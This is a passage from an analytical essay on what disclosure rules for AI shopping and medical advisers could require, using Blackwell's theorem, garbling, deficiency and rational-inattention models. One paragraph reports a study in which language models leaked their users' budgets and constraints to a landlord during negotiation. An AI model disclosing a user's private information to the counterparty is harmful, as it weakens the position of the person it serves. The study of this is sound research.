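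However, it reintroduces the user's goals. Suppose one laptop certainly has quality 6 and another is equally likely to have quality 2 or 10. Milgrom's buyer values them equally, so for that buyer, reporting an average of 6 is full disclosure. A student who needs the laptop for an exam next week might accept a 6 but not risk a 2. An adviser that reports only the average conceals what matters most to that student about the second laptop, which is that it could be a 2.

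The more the adviser knows about the user's goals, the shorter a complete answer can be. If it knows exactly what the user wants, "Buy it" can be full disclosure, because a user who always receives the right recommendation would act no differently after seeing the data. The requirement is then hard to distinguish from a duty to give the right recommendation, and whoever enforces it needs to know what "right" means for that user. An adviser that knows nothing about the user's goals has to pass on every fact that some possible user might need, which is unmanageable. Full disclosure was originally attractive because it made the user's goals irrelevant, but it does so only in this second case.

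Full disclosure would be unmanageable for the user. If a popular laptop has 10,000 customer reviews of 50 words each, they come to half a million words, which would take more than 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Comparing it with another laptop would mean reading that laptop's reviews too. A language model may also know about the manufacturer, the processor and the history of similar models, and it would have to disclose all of that as well.

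Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. Suppose each laptop has ten test scores and the buyer can absorb three. If the scores are independent and come from the same distribution, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the three highest. The buyer infers that none of the other scores is higher than the lowest of those three, but still can't distinguish a laptop with scores of 9, 8, 8 and seven 7s from one with scores of 9, 8, 8 and seven 2s. In this model, the buyer's scepticism leads the salesman to disclose everything relevant only if the buyer can absorb it all.

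### Can an adviser disclose everything and still hide what matters?

Disclosure laws often require firms to reveal a fact without specifying how clearly. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin recreated this situation in the laboratory. Senders had to report their private information truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report. They chose a complex report more than half the time, which benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing complex reports.

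Every sender in this experiment complied with a full disclosure requirement, since anyone who worked through the report could recover the information. In the Bayesian model, a simple report and a complex one are the same signal if they lead to the same posterior. A requirement written in terms of signals can't distinguish them, even though participants acted on them differently. The adviser that wants to sell a laptop with a high failure rate could therefore still comply by mentioning the failure rate on page 19.

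The remedy depends on why receivers make these mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers concluded from receivers' stated beliefs that receivers understood why a sender might choose complexity but overestimated their own ability to read complex reports. The published version leaves open a second possibility, that receivers are naive about the sender's motives. A warning such as "this adviser earns commission" might help a naive receiver, but it would do less for one who already suspects the adviser and wrongly expects to understand the report.

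Banning complexity would also have drawbacks. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, note that company managers sometimes use complex disclosures to obscure and sometimes to inform. They also find that complexity doesn't always rise as a firm's performance gets worse. Some of what investors want to know is complicated, and more sophisticated investors can use the detail. The same is probably true of advice on pensions or medical treatment, where a cap on length could remove an important caveat.

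The requirement could instead let the adviser leave things out to save the user's attention, but this gives up full disclosure. It could also call for a short answer with the full information available on request, but this relies on the user to know when to ask.

### Does full disclosure help a biased user?

Users may also misjudge information they have read and understood. Biased users act on distorted beliefs, so it isn't clear whether more information will leave them better or worse off, as *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) points out.

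*Inform and Persuade* (Bißbort, Heyen and Shayegh, 2026) models a benevolent expert advising a biased user who chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The user either neglects something that affects their payoff or updates their beliefs incorrectly. The expert wants to inform the user but also to steer them away from choices that result from the bias. The paper finds that when the bias is moderate, an intermediate amount of information can leave the user worse off than none, but full disclosure is still optimal.

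*Inform and Persuade* uses a form of malaria that can lie dormant in the liver to illustrate the expert's problem. Certain drugs clear the dormant parasites and prevent relapses, but they can cause a severe breakdown of red blood cells in patients with an inherited enzyme deficiency. A clinician can order a moderately accurate or a highly accurate test for the deficiency. The patient sees the result and decides whether to take the drugs, but may misread the evidence or overlook some of the consequences.

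The two findings are compatible, as a variation on the shopping example shows. The prior and the payoffs are as before, but this user is too keen and buys once the probability that the product is suitable reaches 0.35, rather than 0.5. Suppose reviewers praise every suitable product and nine out of fourteen unsuitable ones, and the adviser passes the reviews on. Praise then raises the user's probability to 0.4, and its absence lowers it to 0.

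| What the user learns | Bayesian user's payoff | Over-keen user's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Whether reviewers praise the product | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Whether the product is suitable | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Bayesian user skips the product whether the reviews are good or bad, so they neither gain nor lose. The over-keen user buys whenever they see praise, which happens three times in four, and most of those purchases are mistakes. The bias harms the over-keen user only when the probability is between 0.35 and 0.5, where the two users would act differently. Full disclosure always moves the probability to 0 or 1, where the over-keen user chooses correctly.

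This works only because the bias is moderate. Someone keen enough to buy a laptop they know is unsuitable gains nothing from learning that it is. Dughmi and Xu's investor, who looks only at short-term returns, has this stronger kind of bias if the outcome is judged by long-term returns, and being certain about the stocks doesn't correct it.

In a model of this kind, full disclosure means that the user learns the state itself, but a real adviser may have only imperfect evidence about it. If the reviews are all it has, sharing everything it knows leaves the over-keen user 0.15 worse off than silence would. *Inform and Persuade* therefore gives a reason to obtain conclusive evidence and share it, which is different from sharing whatever evidence the adviser has.

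A field experiment in Mali also suggests that informing people can backfire. *Do Patients Value High-Quality Medical Care?* reports on the trial, which gave patients and providers in public clinics tailored information about the importance of rapid malaria tests. Training the providers improved the match between patients' malaria status and their treatment by 15–30 percent, but giving the information to patients reduced testing. Patients were also less satisfied with their care despite the better treatment, mainly those whose prior beliefs about having malaria were wrong. An operator that trained its adviser on users' ratings could have the same problem, because users may give low ratings to accurate news they didn't expect. The trial didn't compare full with partial disclosure, so it bears only indirectly on the requirement.

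### Who should receive the disclosure?

The adviser owes full disclosure to its user, not to everyone it deals with on the user's behalf. If a landlord asks about the user's budget during a rent negotiation, for example, a frank answer is honest and helps the landlord, but the user may end up paying higher rent.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested whether language models keep such information to themselves. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. The researchers measured leaks by having a second model, which could not see the user's private record, try to reconstruct the protected facts from each reply, and they gave more weight to more sensitive facts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, leaked 37% by this measure. Training models of that size against such an opponent cut leakage in single exchanges by 31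 to 44 percentage points, while their usefulness at the task improved. Huang and colleagues allow an agent to withhold only what the other side could exploit, and only if it stays truthful and meets its legal and safety obligations.

The duty becomes contradictory if one adviser serves both sides. The lowest rent the landlord would accept is highly relevant to the tenant's decision, and the most the tenant would pay is just as relevant to the landlord's. An adviser that knew both figures couldn't disclose them and also protect each client's position. A specification would have to exempt information the adviser holds in confidence for someone else. It could still require the adviser to tell the tenant that it also acts for the landlord, so that the tenant knows the adviser is withholding something.

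## Is it enough to be at least as informative as a benchmark?

Full disclosure gives users more than they can read. A weaker requirement lets the adviser leave things out as long as its signal is at least as informative as some benchmark signal, such as a product review. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) studies Bayesian persuasion with a minimum like this, because laws and regulations may impose a minimum level of disclosure. Applying this minimum requires a definition of "at least as informative" that works without knowing what a particular user wants.

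### What does "at least as informative" mean?

If there are finitely many states and messages, one can write a signal as a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each message. Each entry is the probability of sending that message in that state, so every row sums to 1. Suppose the benchmark is a review that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the product suits the user. Its matrix $B$, and the matrix $A$ of the shopping adviser's sales-maximising signal, are

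$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3/7&4/7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row is for suitable products and the bottom row is for unsuitable ones. The columns of $B$ are for a good review and a bad review, and the columns of $A$ are for a recommendation and a warning.

Someone could read the adviser's message and randomly replace it with another, using probabilities that depend only on the original message. These probabilities form a matrix $M$, whose entry $M_{jk}$ is the chance of replacing message $j$ with message $k$. The resulting signal has the matrix $AM$. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) defines $B$ as a *garbling* of $A$ if $AM=B$ for some $M$ with no negative entries and rows that sum to 1.

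The sales-maximising signal fails this test. Matching the top row of $B$ requires turning a recommendation into a good review with probability 0.8. If $b$ is the probability of turning a warning into a good review, the bottom row then requires $\tfrac37\times0.8+\tfrac47 b=0.2$. This gives $b=-0.25$, which is not a probability. Full disclosure passes against any benchmark, because its matrix is the identity $I$ and $IB=B$.

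The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that $B$ is a garbling of $A$ if and only if every user, whatever their prior and payoffs, expects to do at least as well with $A$ as with $B$. This result is known as *Blackwell's theorem*.

One direction follows from the argument that full information can't hurt a user. If $B$ is a garbling of $A$, a user who has $A$ can use $M$ to draw a benchmark message and act on that message alone, which gives them exactly what the benchmark would have.

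For the other direction, Liang uses a geometric argument. The garblings of $A$ form a closed convex set. If $B$ lies outside it, a plane separates the two, which means that there are numbers $v(k,\omega)$, one for each benchmark message $k$ and state $\omega$, such that

$$\sum_{\omega,k}v(k,\omega)\,B_{\omega k}\;>\;\sum_{\omega,k}v(k,\omega)\,(AM)_{\omega k}\quad\text{for every } M.$$

Each benchmark message can be read as the name of an action, with $v$ as the payoff from taking it. If the states are equally likely, the left-hand side is proportional to a user's expected payoff from taking the action the benchmark names. The right-hand side covers everything the user could do with $A$, because any strategy for turning the adviser's messages into actions is a matrix $M$. So a user with these payoffs would prefer the benchmark. The shopper is such a user under the sales-maximising signal,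 because they get 0.7 from the adviser and would get 0.8 from the review.

If a comparison holds for one prior that gives every state positive probability, it holds for every prior. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, point out that a user with prior $q$ makes the same choices as a user with prior $p$ whose payoffs in each state $\omega$ are multiplied by $q(\omega)/p(\omega)$. The theorem already covers these rescaled payoffs because it covers all payoffs. The adviser can therefore comply without knowing its users' priors.

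When both matrices are known, testing compliance means looking for a solution to

$$M_{jk}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k M_{jk}=1,\qquad \sum_j A_{\omega j}M_{jk}=B_{\omega k}.$$

These conditions are all linear in the unknown entries of $M$, so this is a *linear program*, a standard kind of problem that software solves quickly. With 50 adviser messages and 5 benchmark messages, there are only 250 unknowns. If no solution exists, the software can return the separating numbers $v$, which describe a user who would be better off with the benchmark. (Estimating $A$ from an adviser's logs is a separate and harder problem.)

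### How much does an 80% accurate review protect the shopper?

A good review has probability $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=0.38$ and raises the shopper's probability that the product is suitable from $0.3$ to $0.24/0.38\approx0.632$. A bad review lowers it to $0.06/0.62\approx0.097$. The shopper buys after a good review and skips after a bad one, and so makes the right choice 80% of the time.

An adviser that must be at least as informative as this review can still add information. Liang gives an equivalent form of Blackwell's theorem in terms of posteriors, under which the adviser may replace each of the benchmark's posteriors with any spread that averages back to it. The adviser has no reason to split the posterior of 0.632, because the shopper already buys at that posterior. It gains by splitting 0.097. After a bad review, it recommends the product if it is suitable, and also in 3 out of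 every 28 cases where it is unsuitable. These extra recommendations have probability $0.06+0.06=0.12$ and lead to a posterior of 0.5, so the shopper buys. After the remaining bad reviews, which have probability 0.50, the adviser gives a warning and the posterior is 0.

Sales are now $0.38+0.12=0.50$, compared with 0.60 without a benchmark. The adviser can't do better, because the shopper's posteriors after a bad review must average 0.097. They can therefore reach 0.5 in at most $0.097/0.5\approx0.194$ of the cases with a bad review, or 0.12 of all cases.

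The shopper's payoff is $0.24+0.06+0.50=0.80$, the same as with the review alone, even though the adviser knows for certain which products are suitable. The extra recommendations leave the shopper indifferent, and the warnings are about products they would have skipped anyway.

The same calculation works for reviews of other accuracies:

| Accuracy of the benchmark review | Chance of a sale | User's expected payoff |
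|---|---|---|
| No benchmark | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 1.00 |

A benchmark guarantees each user only the value that the benchmark itself would give them. A review that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to this shopper, because even a good review raises their probability only to 0.39, which is too low for them to buy. With that review as the benchmark, the adviser can return to its original sales-maximising signal and still comply.

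The requirement also affects how the adviser words its recommendations. If it merged its two kinds of recommendation into a single "Buy it", the shopper's posterior would be $0.3/0.5=0.6$, they would still buy, and their payoff would still be 0.80. But the merged signal fails the test, because its posteriors are 0.6 and 0, and no mixture of those gives 0.632. A more cautious user, who buys only at 0.61 or above, would act on a good review but not on the merged recommendation. Kamenica and Gentzkow's result that an adviser needs only one message per action therefore no longer holds. The adviser has to add a few words to indicate how strong its recommendation is.

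The protection also has a gap, because Blackwell's theorem assumes that the user has no other information. Suppose a fault affects every laptop made in one of two factories. The benchmark is a notice that names the faulty factory, and the state is whether the user's laptop has the fault. If each factory is equally likely to be the faulty one and equally likely to have made the user's laptop, the notice alone is no more informative about this state than silence, so an adviser that says nothing meets the benchmark. But a user who can read the factory's name on the back of the laptop would have learned from the notice whether it has the fault, and learns nothing from the adviser.

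Liang describes a stronger order that rules this out by requiring one signal to remain better whatever else the user observes. The adviser's message meets this requirement if the user can recover the benchmark's message from it. A specification would therefore be safer if it required the adviser to pass on the benchmark's message, as the adviser in the review example does, instead of a different message that is equally informative when considered alone.

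### When can't two signals be compared?

Suppose one laboratory certifies half of all suitable products and no unsuitable ones. Another publishes failure reports on half of all unsuitable products and no suitable ones. A certificate raises the shopper's probability that a product is suitable to 1, and the lack of one lowers it to 0.18. A failure report lowers that probability to 0, and the lack of one raises it to 0.46.

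The shopper is better off with certificates. They buy certified products and get 0.85. With failure reports they would get 0.7, because they would skip every product, reported or not. But a user who can return a laptop cheaply, and so buys whenever the probability is at least 0.1, is better off with failure reports. This user buys even without a certificate, so certificates are useless to them, while a failure report helps them avoid a bad purchase. Because the two users rank the signals differently, neither signal is more informative than the other.

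*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with the same structure. Each of two signals reports one state perfectly and misreports the other 10% of the time, and the signals differ only in which state they misreport. With the paper's payoffs, one signal is worth 1.4 and the other 1.45. Swapping the payoffs between the two states would reverse the ranking.

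This makes the requirement very strict in some cases. Suppose the adviser certified 99% of suitable products rather than half. The shopper would get 0.997, compared with 0.7 from failure reports. But the adviser would still not be at least as informative as a benchmark of failure reports, because the lack of a certificate would lower the shopper's probability that the product is suitable only to 0.004, and no garbling can turn that into 0.

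Signals that only sort the states into groups can also be impossible to rank. The laptop in the earlier example might have no fault, a weak battery or a poor screen. A battery test separates a weak battery from the other two states, and a screen test does the same for a poor screen. Someone who can replace a battery cheaply needs only the screen test, and someone who will use an external monitor needs only the battery test.

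Most buyers want to know only whether the laptop has any fault, because they would skip it if it did. An adviser that answers only that question serves them as well as full disclosure would. But its answer is not at least as informative as the battery test, because "It has a fault" doesn't reveal which fault. The requirement protects users whatever their goals, so it can forbid a short answer that is ideal for the person who asked.

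### Can a rule combine several benchmarks?

A regulator who couldn't choose between two benchmarks might require the adviser to match both. With the battery test and the screen test, this would amount to full disclosure, because every message would have to reveal whether the battery is weak and whether the screen is poor, and those two facts determine the state.

An adviser can match both the certificate benchmark and the failure-report benchmark without revealing everything. It can certify half of the suitable products, report failures in half of the unsuitable ones and say nothing about the rest. Any other signal that matches both benchmarks is at least as informative as this one, so this signal is their *least upper bound*. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) explain in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that a least upper bound always exists when there are two states. For each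 signal, they plot the region of all pairs of probabilities with which a user can act in the two states. With two states, one signal is more informative than another exactly when its region contains the other's. The smallest convex region that contains both signals' regions is also the region of some signal, and that signal is the least upper bound.

However, a second benchmark may add no protection. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that with two states and two actions, the least upper bound is worth exactly as much to the user as the better of the two signals. In this example, the shopper buys certified products and skips the rest, so they get 0.85, as they would with certificates alone.

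With three or more states, there may be no least upper bound, as Bertschinger and Rauh show. Suppose a laptop is good for gaming, good for travel or simply poor, and two reviewers praise each kind with these probabilities:

| | Gaming laptop | Travel laptop | Poor laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Second reviewer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An adviser can match both reviewers by issuing a pair of verdicts with these frequencies. But the benchmarks don't determine how often the two verdicts agree. Here are two signals that comply, with the probabilities for gaming, travel and poor laptops in that order:

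| Verdicts | Agree half the time | Agree three quarters of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both praise | 0.375, 0.375, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 |
| Only the first praises | 0.375, 0.125, 0.25 | 0.25, 0, 0.125 |
| Only the second praises | 0.125, 0.375, 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.125 |
| Neither praises | 0.125, 0.125, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.625 |

If the verdicts agree half the time, praise from both reviewers proves that the laptop isn't poor. If they agree three quarters of the time, it no longer proves this, but praise from only the first reviewer proves that the laptop isn't a travel laptop. Neither signal can reproduce the other's certainty, so neither is more informative. There is no least upper bound, because it would have to be a garbling of both signals and still reproduce each reviewer's verdict, which no signal can do.

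The rule is still coherent, because one can run the linear program once for each benchmark. But no single benchmark can replace the pair, and there is no single least informative way to comply. De Oliveira and colleagues note that with three or more states, the combination that is worst for a user typically depends on that user's decision. The adviser can therefore choose between several ways of disclosing the minimum, and its choice affects which users are worse off.

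### Would a looser comparison work better?

*Mutual information* measures how much a message reduces the user's uncertainty about the state on average, usually in bits. Unlike Blackwell's order, it can rank any two signals. A Blackwell more informative signal always has at least as much mutual information, so an adviser with less than the benchmark doesn't comply, but an adviser with more may not comply either. The 80% accurate review carries about 0.24 bits about whether a product is suitable. If the state also includes which of two equally likely factories made the product, an adviser that reveals only the factory provides one bit, which is more than the review provides, while telling the user nothing about suitability.

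Restricting the state to relevant facts doesn't solve the problem, because relevance depends on the user. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, the user's action matters in only two of three states. A signal that is good at identifying the third state has about twice as much mutual information as the alternative (0.66 bits against 0.31), but is worth only 3/8 to the user, compared with 1/2. Even when suitability is the only fact that counts, certificates have more mutual information than failure reports but are useless to the user who can return laptops cheaply. Rauh and colleagues add that a signal can have at least as much mutual information as another for every possible prior and still be worse for some decision.

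Another approach is to protect fewer kinds of user. The *Lehmann order* covers only *monotone* decisions, such as deciding how much to pay for a laptop of unknown quality. In these decisions, states and actions have a natural ranking, and higher actions are better in higher states. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (Cheng and Kim, 2026) describes how the order relaxes garbling by letting the noise differ between states, as long as it makes high messages more likely in low states than in high ones. Such noise can only weaken the link between good laptops and good messages. In both signals, higher messages must also always favour higher states.

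Suppose the benchmark reviewer praises 40% of poor laptops, 50% of average ones and 80% of good ones. The adviser praises only 20% of poor laptops but otherwise matches the reviewer. The adviser ranks higher than the reviewer in the Lehmann order but not in Blackwell's. If the three grades are equally likely, the adviser's praise leaves the probability that a laptop is average at 1/3, while the reviewer's praise lowers it to 0.29. A journalist who wants a typical laptop for a test would therefore learn something from the reviewer but nothing from the adviser. It seems reasonable to ignore this journalist for the sake of a usable rule about quality.

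The Lehmann order doesn't help the original shopper, though, because it coincides with Blackwell's order when there are only two states, as Cheng and Kim note. It also requires a ranking that users share, and users may disagree about whether a light laptop with a small screen is better than a heavy one with a large screen. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* uses a comparison that covers only people whose payoffs are linear in the state, such as Milgrom's buyer, who cares only about expected quality. That comparison would leave out the student who can't risk a laptop of quality 2 before an exam.

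*Weighted Garbling* (Kim and Obara, 2026) still considers all users but sets a weaker condition. The benchmark is a *weighted garbling* of the adviser's signal if one can reproduce it by changing how often each of the adviser's messages occurs, by the same factor in every state, and then adding noise. With two states, this holds whenever the adviser's most extreme posteriors are at least as extreme as the benchmark's in both directions.

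This condition is much too weak on its own. An adviser that disclosed everything in 1% of conversations and said nothing in the rest would meet it for any benchmark. Kim and Obara show that the order suits people who can repeat the same experiment many times before deciding. An adviser's user can rarely do this, since asking again about the same laptop may produce the same answer.

Kim and Obara define a more useful number, the *size*, which is the smallest possible value of the largest factor needed. A size of 1 is ordinary garbling. A size of $\beta$ guarantees every user at least $1/\beta$ of what they would have gained from the benchmark over having no information, and one can compute the size with a linear program. For example, suppose an adviser discloses everything half the time and otherwise says nothing. Its size relative to the 80% accurate review is 1.2, so every user gets at least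 five sixths of the review's benefit. A shopper whose prior is 0.5 gets exactly five sixths, because their payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 instead of 0.8. The adviser that discloses everything 1% of the time has a size of 60, so it guarantees users only one sixtieth of the review's benefit.

The statistician Lucien Le Cam measured the shortfall in absolute terms. His *deficiency* is the smallest error that remains when one garbles the adviser's signal to imitate the benchmark as closely as possible:

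$$\delta(A,B)=\min_M\max_\omega\tfrac12\sum_k\bigl|(AM)_{\omega k}-B_{\omega k}\bigr|.$$

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no user can lose more than $\delta$ by having the adviser's signal instead of the benchmark, and some user loses exactly $\delta$. The sales-maximising signal has a deficiency of 0.1 compared with the 80% accurate review, and the shopper loses the full 0.1. The adviser that certifies 99% of suitable products has a deficiency of about 0.005 compared with failure reports. A rule that allowed a deficiency of 0.01 would accept this adviser, which is probably the right result.

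That adviser would still fail the weighted garbling test. A user who buys unless they are almost certain that a product is unsuitable gains a little from failure reports and nothing from the certificates, so the adviser doesn't guarantee any fixed fraction of the benefit. Which measure is better depends on whether small absolute losses matter. They usually don't for laptops, but with medicines, a loss of 0.005 on a scale from death to full recovery could be unacceptable.

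An adviser can also exploit a tolerance. If the rule allowed a deficiency of 0.02, the shopping adviser could use its original sales-maximising signal for one user in five and the compliant signal for the rest. Sales would rise from 0.50 to 0.52, and the shopper's average payoff would fall from 0.80 to 0.78. Small tolerances are still worth having because any real adviser will differ slightly from its benchmark, but the regulator should expect a self-interested adviser to use the full amount allowed.

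### Who chooses the benchmark?

Blackwell's theorem doesn't specify what the benchmark should be. The best reason to choose one is that it represents what the user would have learned without the adviser. That would make a search engine a natural benchmark for shopping advice.

A search page shows where each piece of information comes from, but a language model's summary may not. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares readers who know the source of each item with readers who see only its content. The second group sees a garbling of what the first group sees. Suppose a product is equally likely to be suitable or unsuitable, and each review has a one in ten chance of coming from a laboratory that is always right. The other reviews are positive or negative at random. With 20 reviews, a reader who can identify the laboratory's reviews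 chooses correctly about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for a reader who is told only how many reviews were positive.

More data can make up for missing sources. Immorlica and colleagues prove, for two states and two possible messages, that when there are many reviews, a reader without sources can do at least as well as one with sources by reading several times as many reviews. The less informative the average review is, the larger this multiple may have to be. The result assumes no source is systematically misleading. Fake reviews can cancel out the honest ones, and then no amount of data is enough. An adviser held to the standard of a search engine would therefore often have to name its sources, which it can do briefly.

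If the benchmark is everything on the search page, the requirement is again close to full disclosure. If it is only what a typical user takes from the page, the requirement may be very weak, especially if the page puts sponsored products at the top, as it did in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. An operator that also runs the search engine could loosen its own obligations by making the search results worse. Reducing the benchmark's accuracy from 80% to 60% would put the shopper back at 0.70.

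A human professional is a more demanding benchmark for medical or financial advice, but professionals differ in accuracy. Suppose half are always right and half guess, for an average accuracy of 75%. A shopper who knew which kind they had would follow the good ones, ignore the others and get 0.85. An adviser that was right 75% of the time would give them only 0.75. An adviser can therefore match the average professional and still leave clients worse off than they would be with a profession whose good members are easy to recognise. And if the typical professional earns commission, the benchmark may already include the selective disclosure that the rule is meant to prevent.

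An adviser may also be unable to match a professional. Full disclosure meets every benchmark only if the adviser knows the state. If its evidence is imperfect, it can comply only when that evidence is at least as informative as the benchmark. An adviser that communicates by text, for example, cannot examine a patient's abdomen as a doctor can. The regulator would have to restrict the benchmark to what a professional could learn from the same conversation, or require the adviser to refer the patient to a doctor.

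Using the previous version of the same model as the benchmark avoids some of these difficulties, because an operator can give both versions the same questions and information. But being the previous version doesn't make a model a fair standard. If the first version used the sales-maximising signal, every later version could use it too. The requirement would also block some good updates. A new model that was far better for almost everyone would fail if it could no longer give one certain warning that the old model gave.

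Allowing some tolerance would let such updates through, but deficiencies can add up across versions. Ten updates with a tolerance of 0.02 each could leave a user 0.2 worse off. Kim and Obara show that the size of a two-step weighted garbling is at most the product of the sizes of the two steps. If each version had to preserve only five sixths of the previous version's benefit, four updates could leave users with less than half of the original benefit. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every new version with one fixed model as well as with its immediate predecessor.

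## Should the adviser send whatever is best for the user?

An adviser that only has to match a benchmark need not do any better. If the benchmark is an 80% accurate review, the shopping adviser leaves its user with an expected payoff of 0.80, although it has enough information to give them 1.0. A user-optimal rule instead requires the adviser to use whichever feasible signal gives the user the highest expected payoff. This avoids having to decide which review or professional is a fair standard, but someone must still specify the user's payoff, which causes most of the difficulties.

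### When is a bare recommendation enough?

Suppose reading is free and the adviser knows exactly what the user wants. In each state $\omega$, it names the action $a^*(\omega)$ with the highest payoff $u(a,\omega)$ and adds nothing else. A user who hears the name of an action learns that the state is one of those in which this action is best. The action therefore has the highest expected payoff however likely each of those states is, and the user takes it. Their expected payoff is

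$$\sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\,u(a^*(\omega),\omega)=\sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\max_a u(a,\omega)=V_{\text{full}}.$$

No signal can leave the user better off than full disclosure, and the bare recommendation does equally well, so it is user-optimal. The same holds if the adviser has only imperfect evidence, because one can treat each possible body of evidence as a state. For example, a recommendation to buy a product helps the user as much as disclosing the half a million words of reviews behind it would.

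The rule allows some short answers that an informativeness requirement forbids. For a buyer who would skip any faulty laptop, "Skip it" is as useful as learning which part is faulty, but it fails the requirement when the benchmark is a battery test. The rule also excludes every version of the shopping adviser that recommends some unsuitable products. Even the version that recommends only one in seven of them gives the user 0.9 when 1.0 is available. Under the rule, the user takes the best action in every state, so none of the adviser's messages is damaging in Sobel's sense.

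### What if the adviser is wrong about the user's goal?

A recommendation leaves out the facts that a user with a different goal would need. Suppose the adviser's evidence puts the probability that a laptop will suit the user at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, with all three values equally likely. Buying is worth that probability minus the user's *threshold*, and not buying is worth 0. The threshold is higher if the laptop is expensive or the user hates returning things.

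For a user with a threshold of 0.5, the ideal policy is to say "Buy" at 0.6 or above. The user then gains 0.1 or 0.4, each a third of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.167. Without advice, the user would buy every time and gain an average of 0.033.

Suppose the adviser uses this policy with someone whose threshold is 0.8. A Bayesian user who knows the policy learns from "buy" only that the probability is either 0.6 or 0.9, which averages to 0.75. That is below their threshold, so they never buy, and the advice is worthless to them. A user who obeys the advice loses 0.2 on the laptops at 0.6 and gains 0.1 on those at 0.9, for an average of −0.033. If the adviser had stated the probability, either user would have bought only at 0.9 and gained an average of 0.033.

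| User's threshold | No advice | "Buy" at 0.6 or above, Bayesian user | "Buy" at 0.6 or above, obedient user | Probability stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.033 | 0.033 |

The adviser doesn't need to know the user's exact threshold. The same policy is ideal for every threshold between 0.1 and 0.6, and a user with a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 should hear "Buy" only at 0.9. So the adviser could ask one question, such as whether the user would still want the laptop if there were a 40% chance of having to send it back.

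An adviser that earns commission has little reason to ask users what they want. If it treats an obedient user with a threshold of 0.8 as if their threshold were 0.5, it sells a laptop two times in three instead of one, and it can describe the error as an honest estimate. A rule requiring the adviser to do what is best for the user is easy to evade if the adviser also decides what the user wants.

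In this example, the adviser could avoid the problem by stating the probability, and "60% likely to suit you" is hardly longer than "Buy it". But this works only because these users differ in a single number. Someone who wants a light laptop and someone who wants a quiet one also mean different things by "suit".

It is sometimes unclear which of a single user's goals should count. For Dughmi and Xu's investor, full disclosure is best in the short term but not in the long term. A specification has to define its measure of user welfare, because otherwise two incompatible signals can both count as user-optimal.

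### When does withholding information improve decisions?

So far we have assumed that the user reads everything without effort. In practice, reading takes effort, and people ignore part of what they could read. Economists call a user who weighs the benefit of attention against this effort *rationally inattentive*. In *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022) ask what a well-meaning adviser should tell such a user.

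In their model, the state $\theta$ is one of several numbers, and the user tries to choose a number $a$ as close to it as possible. Their *material* payoff is $-(a-\theta)^2$, so their best choice is the expected value of the state. The adviser picks a signal. Before seeing any message, the user decides how much of that signal to take in, and can settle for any garbling of it. If the garbling leads to posteriors $\nu$, the attention cost is

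$$\kappa\,E\,\lVert \nu-\mu_0\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities and $\kappa$ sets how costly attention is. The further the user's beliefs move from the prior, the more they pay.

The user maximises their material payoff minus this attention cost, while the adviser cares only about the user's material payoff. Lipnowski and colleagues compare the adviser to a teacher who wants a student to do well in an exam, or a doctor who wants a patient to make sound medical decisions.

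With two states, this adviser should always disclose everything. Suppose an exam contains only true statements (state 1) and false ones (state 0), and the student answers with a number between 0 and 1. A student who thinks a statement is true with probability $x$ answers $x$ and expects a squared error of $x(1-x)$. If the prior probability was $\mu$, the two entries in their list of probabilities have each moved by $x-\mu$, in opposite directions, so the net payoff is

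$$-x(1-x)-2\kappa(x-\mu)^2.$$

The coefficient of $x^2$ is $1-2\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is below 1/2, the curve bends upwards, so spreading out the student's beliefs raises the average payoff and the student reads everything. If $\kappa$ is above 1/2, the curve bends downwards and the student reads nothing. A teacher who withheld information would therefore deprive only students with $\kappa$ below 1/2.

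The result doesn't depend on squared errors. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) shows that full information is best for every decision if there is only one issue to learn about, but not if there are several. With two states, the only issue is which of them is true. Attention costs therefore give the adviser no reason to withhold anything from the original shopper, who only wants to know whether a product is suitable.

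With three states, the user also has to decide which differences are worth their attention. In the teacher example, each answer on the exam is true (1), uncertain (0) or false (−1), and the student can give any number from −1 to 1.

Consider two messages with probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$ that lead to beliefs $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ and to answers $a_1$ and $a_2$. A student who doesn't bother to tell them apart increases their expected squared error by $\tfrac{P_1P_2}{P_1+P_2}(a_1-a_2)^2$ and saves $\tfrac{P_1P_2}{P_1+P_2}\,\kappa\lVert\nu_1-\nu_2\rVert^2$ in attention. The fraction is the same in both expressions, so it cancels, and the student keeps the two messages apart only if

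$$|a_1-a_2|\ \ge\ \sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert\nu_1-\nu_2\rVert.$$

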